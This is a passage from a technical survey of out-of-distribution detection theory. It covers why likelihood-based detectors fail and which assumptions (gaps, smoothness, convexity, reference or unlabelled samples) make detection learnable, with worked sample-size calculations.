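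Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that inputs with high likelihood need not be typical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent standard Gaussians, the density would be highest at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical draw. Yet nearly all draws would lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre, because there is so much more space at that distance. The region that contains nearly all draws is called the *typical set*. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag inputs whose log-likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. They acknowledge that their test can fail if the foreign distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, propose another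 test that also starts from the difference between typical and high-density regions.

Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation when it is applied to the true distribution of the images. It would require house numbers to lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, but they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples, though they admit that this can't be tested. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and higher probability, so small size and high probability alone cannot justify flagging the all-heads sequence.

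Their own explanation is that the model is slightly wrong. Suppose that D_in is uniform on a million images, and that a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has probability 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ for each familiar one, so the model ranks every foreign image above every familiar one. Yet it is an excellent model by the usual measures, because it generates familiar images 99% of the time and its average log-likelihood on familiar data drops only from −13.82 to −13.83.

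Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, separate two influences on the average log-likelihood of a dataset:

average log-likelihood = −(divergence of the data from the model) − (entropy of the data).

Entropy measures how varied the data are. In the example with a million images, the divergence is 0.01 for the familiar data and 4.61 for the foreign data, so the model fits the foreign data much worse. But the foreign data's entropy is only 9.21, compared with 13.82 for the familiar data, and this difference slightly more than offsets the worse fit. A collection of images with little variety can therefore get a high likelihood from a model that fits it badly.

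Two experiments support the view that the models cause the detection failures. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that this common type of model learns correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to its training images. Zhang and colleagues retrained their clothing model to give digits a low likelihood. The AUC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The same architecture can therefore represent a good detector, but the training needed examples of the foreign data. Neither experiment shows that the true distributions are disjoint.

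If the supports don't overlap, a perfect model would detect every foreign input, but the results on the separate space show that a finite sample cannot guarantee a good enough model. If the supports do overlap, a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than the true distribution does. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained model as the true distribution and trained a second, less accurate model on 40,000 of its samples. When the foreign inputs were photographs of celebrities, the true density had an AUC of 0.96 and the second model had 0.98.

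### Why a perfect density is not enough

The value of a density depends on how we record the inputs. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, which is highest for large numbers. If we record x² instead, the density is the same everywhere. If we record x⁴, the density is highest for small numbers. Each recording contains the same information, but a detector that flags low densities would flag small numbers if we record x and large numbers if we record x⁴.

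Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not depend on the choice of units for the inputs. They assume that inputs are continuous and that the density is above zero everywhere in the input space. If that space is convex, some invertible change of units makes the density flat, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any input. Other changes can give each point almost any density. This happens in any number of dimensions and even with a perfect model, so the problem is separate from estimation error.

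Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of units can move a foreign input into the support of D_in, so the argument does not affect detection when the supports are disjoint. The argument also does not apply to the exact probabilities of digital images, which stay the same if we relabel the images, but it does apply to the many methods that estimate a continuous density over pixels or a network's internal features.

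The best possible ranking, by the ratio of the familiar density to the foreign one, does not depend on how the data are recorded, because changing from x to x⁴, for example, multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. Ranking by the familiar density alone amounts to assuming that the foreign density is flat, and whether it is flat does depend on how the data are recorded. If we rank by the density of x⁴, we are assuming that foreign inputs have density 4x³ in terms of x, so choosing how to record the data involves an assumption about where foreign inputs lie.

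## Restrictions that make detection learnable, and what they cost

A guarantee against misses has to come from what the learner knows about the domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri turn this knowledge into a detector with one general procedure. Given a training sample S, the learner considers every domain in the space whose ID support contains S. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the OOD support in all of these domains:

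B(S) = ⋂ (complement of supp D_out), over all domains in the space with S ⊆ supp D_in.

The true domain is one of these, so the detector never accepts a foreign input, however small the sample. Its only errors are false alarms, and the learner can keep drawing examples until those are rare enough. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable if the false alarm rate of B(S) shrinks to zero on every domain. It is uniformly learnable if a single bound on how fast the rate shrinks to zero holds for all domains.

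The procedure flags everything over the total space, because any input could be out-of-distribution, even one in the sample. Over the separate space, it accepts exactly the training inputs, so on continuous data it flags every new input. A useful restriction has to let the learner accept some inputs it has not seen.

### A gap of known size

Fang and colleagues call a domain space *τ-far-OOD* if, for some fixed τ above zero, every domain in it satisfies

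dist(supp D_in, supp D_out) > τ.

*Near-OOD* detection has no equally precise definition. Fang and colleagues use the term for foreign data that resemble the familiar data in content or style and may overlap with them. Garov and Chaudhuri use it for detection without a guaranteed gap.

In a τ-far space, no foreign input lies within distance τ of a training input. If the space contains all τ-far domains, any input farther than τ from every training input might be foreign, because the familiar data might consist only of the training inputs. The general procedure therefore flags a new input exactly when its distance to the nearest training input exceeds τ. Many practical detectors also use distances to nearest neighbours.

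This learner's false alarm rate shrinks to zero under every D_in, so detection is non-uniformly learnable. As the whole-number examples showed, it is not uniformly learnable, because familiar data may lie in any number of distant places. Similarly, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) describes a class that can be learned from positive examples alone, but only if the sample size may depend on the target.

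Detection becomes uniformly learnable if the ID support also has a diameter below a known number R, because a fixed number of small cells then covers the support. Fang and colleagues had assumed that the whole input space is bounded, but Garov and Chaudhuri bound only the ID data, so OOD inputs may lie anywhere beyond the gap.

The learner must know τ in advance. Knowing only that some gap exists does not help, because every domain in the impossibility proof for the separate space has one. Supports are closed sets, so two disjoint supports always have a gap between them if one is bounded. If the learner assumes a gap of 0.2 and the real gap is 0.1, it may miss every foreign input. Assuming too small a gap causes no misses, but it can greatly increase the number of training inputs needed.

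### How many training inputs a gap requires

Suppose the familiar data lie in a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. Divide the cube into cells of side τ/√d, so that the diagonal of each cell is τ. If a cell contains a training input, the ball around that input covers the whole cell. A new familiar input can therefore cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no training inputs. By the bound that we used for the memorising learner, the expected probability of the empty cells after n draws is at most

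(number of cells)/(e·n), with about (√d/τ)^d cells.

For τ = 0.2 and d = 2, we need 8 cells per side, or 64 in total, so about 2,400 training inputs are enough for an expected false alarm rate of 1%. In ten dimensions, with 16 cells per side, the corresponding number of training inputs is about 4 × 10¹³.

These are upper bounds, and a learner may need far fewer inputs. For a lower bound, we can place a grid of points 0.25 apart in the cube, five along each side. Any split of the grid into familiar and foreign points meets the required gap of 0.2, so the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any sample size up to a third of the number of grid points. We use an OOD share α of 0.2 in the last column of the table.

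| Dimensions | Cells | Inputs that are enough for an expected false alarm rate of 1% and no misses | Inputs with which no learner can guarantee a risk below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2,400 | 8 |
| 3 | 729 | 27,000 | 41 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 9.2 million | 1,041 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹³ | 3.3 million |

The two bounds are far apart, but both grow exponentially with the dimension. Halving τ doubles the number of cells along each side, which multiplies the total by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

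The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of high dimensions, because a gap of 0.2 is small in a ten-dimensional cube, whose diagonal is about 3.2. If τ is instead a fifth of the diagonal, five cells per side are enough in any dimension. Ten dimensions then require about 360 million training inputs, which is far fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension.

To guarantee a low false alarm rate with high probability, and not only on average, the learner needs more data. With M cells, (M/ε)·ln(M/δ) inputs are enough, or about 56,000 in two dimensions for ε = δ = 0.01. (Garov and Chaudhuri print ln(M/ε), but their argument requires ln(M/δ).)

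Low-dimensional structure in the data can greatly reduce these numbers, because we only need to count cells that intersect the ID support. The argument works for any pieces of diameter at most τ, not only cubes. Suppose the ID data lie on a curve of length 3 in the ten-dimensional cube. We can cut the curve into 15 pieces of length 0.2, so 552 training inputs are enough instead of 4 × 10¹³. The learner needs no information about the curve or its dimension, because it only computes distances.

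Real measurements also contain noise, which moves inputs off the curve. If the noise is unbounded, the observed inputs have no gap, even if the clean signal has one. The estimator in *Support and distribution inference from noisy data* (2023) recovers the support of the clean signal without knowing its dimension or the distribution of the noise. It does so more slowly when the signal has heavier tails.

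Statisticians have studied unions of balls as estimates of a support since work by Devroye and Wise in 1980. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) reports that, under conditions on the shape of the support, the error of this estimate shrinks at a rate of (log n/n)^(1/p) for n points in p dimensions. The error is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either the support or its estimate to the other set. If we ignore constants, 10,000 points give an error of about 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.5 in ten.

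### Smooth densities

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results without a fixed gap, if the supports are disjoint and one of the two densities is smooth. A density f is *Hölder-continuous* with constants γ and C if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ for all x and y.

For γ = 1, this limits the slope of the density to C.

The first restriction is that the foreign density is smooth. This rules out the construction in the impossibility proof for the separate space, which places all the foreign data in a tiny gap between familiar inputs. On a line, with γ = 1, the foreign density is zero at both ends of a gap of length g, so the gap contains at most Cg²/4 of the foreign probability. For C = 4 and g = 0.001, that bound is one millionth.

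The learner divides the region into cells and accepts every cell that contains a training input. The foreign density is zero at that input, so elsewhere in the cell it is at most Cd^γ, where d is the length of the cell's diagonal. The learner may therefore miss some foreign inputs, but small cells keep the miss rate low.

If γ = C = 1 and the familiar data lie in the unit cube, cells with a diagonal of 0.01 keep the miss rate at most 1%. In one dimension there are 100 such cells, and 3,679 training inputs are enough for an expected false alarm rate of 1%. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10²⁶ training inputs.

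If the familiar density is smooth instead, foreign inputs can all lie at a single point. The familiar density is zero at that point and small nearby, so any cell that touches the OOD support has little familiar probability. The learner counts the training inputs in each cell and accepts only cells with enough of them. It flags familiar inputs in the other cells, but such inputs make up little of the familiar data when the cells are small.

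For example, suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their density has a slope of at most 4. If the interval is divided into 320 cells, any cell that touches the OOD support has a familiar probability of at most 0.004%. The learner needs about 800,000 training inputs to reliably distinguish such cells from those that matter for the false alarm rate. With probability 99%, it then has no misses and a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If a known gap of 0.2 replaces the smoothness assumption, the learner needs 622 training inputs for the same guarantee.

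For both kinds of smoothness, detection is uniformly learnable if the ID support has a diameter below a known R, and only non-uniformly learnable otherwise. A learner that does not know R can first find a ball that contains most of the ID data. It takes (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) draws, or 212 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and centers the ball on the first input, with a radius that reaches the farthest one. This ball very probably contains all but ε/2 of the ID probability, and the learner can ignore everything outside it. This step needs the same number of draws for every distribution, but the total sample size has no common bound because the size of the ball varies.

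Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that most standard distributions, such as the Gaussian, are smooth enough. But a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so no foreign distribution can have a support disjoint from it. Cutting off the tails bounds its support but creates a jump at the cut, which violates Hölder continuity. A uniform density also jumps at its edges. To satisfy both conditions, a familiar density has to fall continuously to zero before the foreign data begin.

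### Convex supports

Another restriction is that the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. The support then contains the *convex hull* of the training sample, which is the smallest convex set containing the sample. If the ID and OOD supports are also disjoint, no input in the hull can be OOD. An input outside the hull might be OOD, because the ID support might be no larger than the hull, so the general procedure accepts exactly the inputs in the hull.

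On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. A new familiar input falls outside it only if it is the smallest or largest of all n + 1 inputs, which happens with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 199 training inputs, the expected false alarm rate is at most 1% for every D_in. Detection is therefore uniformly learnable on a line, even if the learner knows no constants and foreign inputs lie arbitrarily close to the end of the familiar range.

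The guarantee fails in two or more dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a D_in that spreads a small probability ε evenly over the inside of a circle and the rest evenly along the circle itself. The hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the training inputs, so the detector flags almost every new input from the circle. Its false alarm rate is at least 1 − ε for every sample size.

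No other learner can solve this problem. If we cut a thin slice off the disc with a straight line, the remaining shape is still convex, and the foreign inputs may lie on the arc that we removed. A finite sample very probably misses a thin enough slice, so the slices have the same role as the small gaps in the proof for the separate space. Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that no learner can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α), even non-uniformly. (The printed proof puts a little familiar probability on a point outside the disc, which breaks convexity, but the argument works without it.)

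The example depends on D_in placing positive probability exactly on the boundary of its support. If D_in has a density, the boundary of its convex support has probability zero, and detection with the convex hull of the training inputs is non-uniformly learnable. An input lies in the hull if every flat surface through it has a training input on each side. For any point strictly inside the support, each side has positive probability, so the hull will eventually contain the point after enough draws.

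The number of draws needed depends on how much familiar probability lies near the boundary, and no single number is enough for every distribution, even if the support is bounded. For any N, almost all the familiar probability could lie in some of 3N tiny discs at the corners of a regular polygon. The hull of any selection of these discs leaves out the others, so the remaining discs may be foreign. By the no-free-lunch theorem, N draws are then not enough.

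In any dimension, the hull's expected false alarm rate is the expected number of corners of the hull of n + 1 inputs, divided by n + 1. This is because a new input falls outside the hull of n training inputs only if it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. On a line, the hull has only two corners, so the rate is 2/(n + 1). In the circle example, nearly every input is a corner, so the rate is close to 1.

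High-dimensional data behave more like the circle. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent continuous measurements, and the learner has 1,000 training inputs. A new input can lie in the hull only if every measurement is within the range of the training data. The probability of this is (1 − 2/1,001)^1,000, or about 13.5%, so the detector flags at least 86% of familiar inputs. It may flag a smaller share of familiar images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. A better method of estimating the support would help only to a limited extent. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) credits Korostelev and Tsybakov with proving that the hull is the maximum-likelihood estimate of a convex support and has the best possible worst-case rate.

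Convexity also rules out familiar data that form several separate clusters. A weaker condition allows clusters and holes if the gaps are wide enough. Every point outside the support must lie in an open ball of known radius r that doesn't intersect the support. The general procedure then flags an input if some open ball of radius r contains it but no training input. This detector has no misses, and its false alarm rate still shrinks to zero if the boundary of the support has probability zero. The learner must know r, but unlike τ, r describes only the familiar data.

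### A finite list of familiar distributions

If there are only finitely many ID distributions, the compatibility condition makes detection uniformly learnable, because the learner can identify the distribution and return a rule stored for it. To identify the distribution, Fang and colleagues' learner also stores a reference sample for each one and picks the sample closest to the training data, using a distance between distributions called the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

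Suppose familiar inputs are uniform on either the interval from 0 to 1 or the interval from 0 to 2, and foreign inputs always lie above the interval's upper end. The learner accepts everything up to 2 if it has seen a number above 1, and otherwise everything up to 1. With seven draws, it chooses the right rule with probability above 99%.

The learner uses the training data only to identify an entry on the list. The stored rules already contain all its information about foreign inputs. Fang and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing out that researchers only ever have finitely many datasets, but the condition limits the number of possible distributions, not datasets. Infinitely many distributions could have produced a hospital's one set of scans, and nobody has a list that is sure to include the right one.

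### Densities with upper and lower bounds

The last restriction in Fang and colleagues' work uses a known reference distribution μ over the inputs. The equal mixture ½D_in + ½D_out must have a density relative to μ that lies between 1/b and b throughout the support of μ. The hypothesis class H must have a finite VC dimension (or the equivalent for several familiar classes) and contain a perfect rule for every domain. Among the rules that make no errors on the training data, the learner picks the one that flags the most of μ as out-of-distribution.

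The following argument shows why this works when the task is only to detect.

1. A perfect rule g divides the inputs into a familiar region and a foreign region. In the familiar region, D_in has a density of at least 2/b. In the foreign region, D_out has a density of at most 2b.
2. Let h be the learner's rule, and let m be the share of μ that h wrongly flags in the familiar region. The false alarm rate R_in(h) is then at least 2m/b.
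3. The perfect rule also fits the training data, so h flags at least as much of μ as g does. The share of μ that h wrongly accepts in the foreign region is therefore at most m.
4. The miss rate R_out(h) is at most 2bm, which by step 2 is at most b²·R_in(h).

The false alarm rate thus limits the miss rate, and the training data are enough to control false alarms. For b = 10, a false alarm rate of 0.01% guarantees a miss rate of at most 1%. Finite VC dimension helps here, although it did not in the separate space. Fang and colleagues prove that the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, uniformly over the domain space. They obtain a similar guarantee for the AUC here, but not for finite lists.

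The density bounds are a strong assumption. The familiar and foreign data together must fill the whole support of μ, and each must occupy at least 1/(2b) of it. If b is 10 and μ is uniform over all possible pixel patterns, at least 5% of all patterns must be familiar. Brain scans make up far less than that, because almost all patterns are noise. A reference distribution that meets the condition must be concentrated on plausible images, both familiar and foreign, in roughly the right proportions.

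### The restrictions compared

The table assumes that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint in all but two cases. The finite list requires only compatibility, and the bounded density requires only that H contains a perfect rule. R is an upper bound on the diameter of the ID support.

| Restriction | What the learner accepts | Learnability | What the learner must know | Side restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
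| ID support bounded, nothing else | No learner succeeds | None | – | ID |
| Supports more than τ apart | Inputs within τ of a training input | Non-uniform; uniform with R | τ | OOD, relative to ID |
| OOD density Hölder-continuous | Cells with a training input | Non-uniform; uniform with R | γ, C | OOD |
| ID density Hölder-continuous | Cells with enough training inputs | Non-uniform; uniform with R | γ, C | ID |
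| ID support convex, one dimension | Interval spanned by the sample | Uniform | Nothing more | ID |
| ID support convex, two or more dimensions | No learner succeeds | None | – | ID |
| The same, and D_in has a density | Convex hull of the sample | Non-uniform only | Nothing more | ID |
| Finitely many ID distributions | Whatever the stored rule accepts | Uniform | The list and a good rule for each entry | Both |
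| Mixture density between 1/b and b | Rule that fits the sample and flags most of μ | Uniform | μ and H, and b to set the sample size | Both |

All these results also hold for systems that classify as well as detect, at least if the supports are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri show that in that case, a learnable detector followed by a learnable classifier performs close to the best combined system. Together they need at most the sum of the training examples that each part needs with ε/2 and δ/2.

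### What training data can check

Restrictions on the ID side look safer because the learner can sometimes refute them with its sample from D_in. Two training inputs farther apart than R show that R is too small, and a sharp jump in a large histogram can show that C is too small. But a sample cannot confirm that a density is smooth, because a smooth distribution and the same distribution with a tiny gap produce almost the same samples. It also cannot refute that a support is convex, because even if the sample has a large hole in the middle, D_in may have a very small but nonzero probability there.

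Confirming that data come from a specific distribution is no easier. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that no test can establish that an arbitrary distribution is close to a Gaussian in total variation distance. The same problem arises in goodness-of-fit testing with too many categories. A distribution that picks at random from a million stored Gaussian draws is as far from the Gaussian as possible in total variation distance, but 100 draws from it almost always look Gaussian.

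In supervised learning, *testable learning* avoids this difficulty by testing only what the guarantee requires. The test must pass if the assumption about the distribution holds, and whenever it passes, the learner's rule must be nearly optimal, even if the assumption is false. An OOD learner can do something similar for false alarms, so it can keep them rare without verifying R, smoothness or convexity, but it cannot do this for misses.

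The sample provides no evidence about an assumption that concerns only the OOD data, such as a smooth OOD density, and it cannot confirm a gap between ID and OOD data. Even the restrictions labelled "ID" in the table also assume that OOD data lie outside the ID support.

Guarantees for practical detectors often rely on stronger assumptions of this kind. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (2025) assumes that a network's internal features are Gaussian both within each familiar class and for foreign data. It checks the first assumption on familiar data, but training data cannot be used to check the second. The guarantee also concerns the difference between the average familiar and foreign scores, which does not by itself limit the miss rate.

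A theorem in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes that the average foreign score exceeds the average familiar score by at least Δ. If the familiar scores have standard deviation σ, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a false alarm rate of at most 4σ²/Δ², which is 1% for σ = Δ/20. The theorem states that the whole detection risk vanishes as σ shrinks, but the proof bounds only false alarms. Suppose 99% of foreign inputs score the same as the average familiar input and the other 1% score 100Δ higher. The averages then differ by exactly Δ, but the detector misses 99% of foreign inputs.

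For the union of balls, the user can avoid assuming a gap τ by choosing the radius r with a calibration set, for example to get a false alarm rate of about 5%. The detector then flags every input farther than r from the training data, whatever D_out is. But the user cannot tell from the familiar data whether the foreign inputs that matter lie that far away.

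## Replacing assumptions with further data

The restrictions so far depend on assumptions about foreign inputs that familiar data cannot confirm. A second sample can replace part of such an assumption with evidence. This sample may be archived scans of all kinds, unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will run, or known examples of foreign inputs. The user still has to assume something about how it relates to the inputs the detector will receive later.

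### Learning from positive examples alone

Learning theorists have studied the one-sample problem since the 1980s as *positive-only learning*. An unknown rule from a known class H divides the inputs into a positive and a negative region. The learner sees only positive examples, but its errors count in both regions. If "positive" means familiar, this is OOD detection with the extra assumptions that familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap and that H contains the rule that separates them.

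Natarajan introduced the model in 1987 and determined which classes allow a learner to return a rule from H that never accepts a negative input. Even half-planes, the rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line, do not allow this. Later work showed that half-planes remain unlearnable even if the learner may return a rule outside H and may accept some negative inputs.

If many points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. All the out-of-distribution inputs could therefore be at one point, with the in-distribution inputs spread evenly over the others. By the no-free-lunch argument, a sample of any given size is too small to guarantee detection when there are enough points, even though the VC dimension of half-planes is only 3.

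Gereb-Graus proved in 1989 that a class is learnable from positive examples if and only if the finite intersections of its rules have finite VC dimension, as *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* recounts. As in Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure, the learner accepts an input only if every rule in H that fits the sample accepts it. Intervals are learnable because their intersections are also intervals. Half-planes are not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which have infinite VC dimension. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) points out that unions of two intervals are also unlearnable. Intersections of such unions can have any number of gaps.

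A learner that must return a member of H has a harder task, because the intersection may lie outside H. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* proves that such a learner exists exactly when H has finite VC dimension and *uniform exterior separability*. The second condition means that for every η above zero, there is a number M that works for all samples. Any sample that fits some rule in H must have a list of M rules in H that all accept it, and at most a fraction η of these rules may accept any given input outside the intersection. The learner picks a rule from the list at random, so it is unlikely to accept any given foreign input.

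For example, let H contain the rules that accept only the number 1, only the number 2, or the three numbers 1, 2 and i for some i above 2. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, with many of each, the intersection is {1, 2}, which is not in H. The learner can instead choose i at random from 2,000 numbers and accept 1, 2 and i. Its expected share of wrongly accepted inputs is then at most 1/2,000, so the probability that this share exceeds 5% is at most 1%. This class is a counterexample to Natarajan's conjecture that a learner restricted to H can succeed only if H contains all such intersections. For some other classes, a learner restricted to H can succeed only if it makes random choices.

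### Adding a reference sample

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the learner a second, unlabelled sample from a reference distribution D_ref. Let D_test be the mixture of familiar and foreign inputs on which the detector will run. They assume that for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1, every set S of inputs satisfies

D_test(S) ≤ (1/σ)·D_ref(S)^(1/q).

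For q = 1, the condition is that no kind of input is more than 1/σ times as common in the test data as in the reference data. The reference sample must therefore include every kind of foreign input that matters, but it can also contain plenty of irrelevant material. For example, if half of the sample comes from D_test and the other half from anywhere, the condition holds with σ = 1/2.

Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

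(d + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

examples from each of the two samples are enough for a total risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For half-planes with σ = 1/2, q = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 12,000. With q = 2, which allows the reference data to contain much less of some foreign kinds, it is about 19 million.

The algorithm works in rounds.

1. Among the rules in H that accept every familiar example, choose one that accepts the fewest reference examples.
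2. Remove the reference examples that this rule flags.
3. Repeat with the remaining reference examples, for 1/(σε)^q rounds in total.
4. Accept a new input only if all the chosen rules accept it.

No round removes more reference examples than the round before it, because the same rule was available in the earlier round. The last round therefore removes at most a fraction (σε)^q of the reference sample. The true rule was also available in that round and would have removed no more, so at most this fraction of the reference sample is foreign and still accepted. By the assumed inequality, and ignoring sampling error, foreign inputs that are still accepted make up at most (1/σ)·σε = ε of the test data. False alarms stay rare because every chosen rule accepts all the familiar examples.

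One round may not be enough, because the first rule may remove irrelevant material instead of foreign inputs. Lee and colleagues give an example with familiar numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1 and reference numbers from −2 to 2. The foreign inputs may lie either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. A rule with a single cut-off can exclude only one side, and if that is the wrong side, it misses every foreign input. Two such rules, one for each side, together accept only the interval from −1 to 1, which is correct in both cases.

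The guarantee limits the total risk, so it only weakly limits the miss rate when foreign inputs are rare. If 10% of inputs are foreign (α = 0.1), a detector with a total risk of 5% can still miss half of them. To keep the miss rate at 5%, the learner needs ε = 0.005, which multiplies the sample size by 100 for q = 1.

If one of ten archives satisfies the condition but the user doesn't know which, the user can mix all ten in equal parts. For q = 1 this divides σ by ten, so the learner again needs about 100 times as many examples. Finding the best rule in each round can also take very long. Lee and colleagues give a faster method for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, but its running time typically still grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. For unions of at most k intervals on a line, Kouridakis and colleagues reduce the running time to a polynomial in k and 1/ε.

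### Unlabelled inputs from the test mixture

If the second sample comes from D_test itself, the learner no longer needs to assume that familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the familiar sample from the unlabelled one, subject to a limit on false alarms. Although the unlabelled sample also contains familiar inputs, this gives the right detector, because

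f_test(x)/f_in(x) = (1 − α) + α·f_out(x)/f_in(x).

The two ratios rank inputs in the same order whenever α is above zero. The learner can therefore estimate the best possible ranking without seeing a labelled foreign input or knowing α, even though that ranking depends on the foreign density.

In the earlier example with two inputs a and b, if α = 1/2 and all foreign inputs are at one of them, that input makes up 75% of the unlabelled data and the other makes up 25%. A hundred unlabelled inputs are then almost certainly enough to tell which one is foreign.

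For a class of VC dimension V, Blanchard and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate exceeds the lowest one possible under the false alarm limit by at most a constant times

(1/α)·√((V·ln k + ln(1/δ))/k),

where k is the size of the smaller sample. The false alarm rate may also exceed its limit slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The factor 1/α appears because foreign inputs are only a fraction α of the unlabelled data. If α is 1%, mistakes on 0.1% of that data can amount to 10% of the foreign inputs. The required sample size therefore grows like 1/α².

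However, the unlabelled data do not determine α. A sample with 75% a and 25% b shows only that α is at least 1/2. It fits α = 1/2 with every foreign input at a, but it also fits α = 3/4 with five sixths of the foreign inputs at a and the rest at b. The rule "flag only a" catches every foreign input in the first case and misses one in six in the second.

To identify α, Blanchard and colleagues need a further condition, essentially that D_out is not a mixture that includes some of D_in. Without it, they can still compute a lower confidence limit for α. Testing whether α is zero amounts to the *two-sample problem* in statistics, which is deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution.

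### Limiting the miss rate with a bound on α

If the user knows α, the learner can estimate the miss rate itself. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use any detector that computes a score. At a given threshold, let A_in, A_test and A_out be the fractions of familiar, test and foreign inputs that the detector accepts. Since A_test = (1 − α)·A_in + α·A_out, the miss rate is

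A_out = [A_test − (1 − α)·A_in]/α.

For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the detector accepts 90% of familiar inputs and 82% of test inputs. The miss rate is then (0.82 − 0.81)/0.1 = 10%. If the estimate of A_test is off by one percentage point, the estimated miss rate is off by ten percentage points.

The algorithm picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms at which the estimated miss rate is at most a target, say 5%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most ε above the target if each of the two samples contains more than

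½·ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ)))·(1/ε²)·((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. The table compares this number, for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, with the work of collecting labelled foreign inputs instead. By a standard bound on estimated distributions, 1,060 of these are enough to estimate the miss rate at every threshold to within five percentage points.

| OOD share α | Inputs needed in each sample, without labels | Test inputs to inspect for about 1,060 foreign ones |
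|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,800 | 2,120 |
| 0.1 | 432,000 | 10,600 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 million | 21,200 |
| 0.01 | 47 million | 106,000 |

The guarantee holds for any score, but it does not limit false alarms. If the scores are random, the detector must flag about 95% of all inputs to keep the miss rate near 5%. The guarantee also requires foreign inputs to keep coming from the same D_out, although α may change after training.

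A user who knows only an upper bound on α can safely use it in place of α if the score is *admissible*, meaning that at every threshold the detector accepts at least as large a fraction of familiar inputs as of test inputs. In the example, a bound of 0.2 raises the estimated miss rate from 10% to 50%, so the algorithm chooses a stricter threshold and causes more false alarms. Liu and colleagues say that most reasonable detectors are admissible. But a generative model that assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training photographs is not admissible, and using a bound above the true α with its score can hide misses.

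Liu and colleagues suggest getting the bound from domain knowledge, earlier data or inspecting some test inputs. For example, if none of 299 randomly chosen scans is foreign, α is below 1% with 95% confidence. In their experiments with artificial data, the detection rate often fell short of its target when α and the samples were small, as the theorem predicts.

### Abstaining on an arbitrary test set

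The methods described so far need test inputs from one stable mixture. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow arbitrary test inputs, even ones an adversary picks after seeing the training data. Their learner receives familiar examples with labels and the whole test set without labels, and it may abstain on some inputs. They assume that a rule in a known class of VC dimension d gives the correct label for every input, including the test inputs.

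The learner looks for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. It first fits a classifier h to the labelled data. It then searches for another rule that fits the same data but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs that it still accepts. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two rules disagree and searches again. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The correct rule also fits the labelled data, so when the search ends, the learner accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε of the test inputs.

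The learner also rarely abstains on familiar inputs. No training input lies in a region where two of these rules disagree, so after n examples, the probability that a familiar input falls in any one such region is roughly d·ln(n)/n or less. With 1/ε regions, the total probability is at most ε if n is about d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

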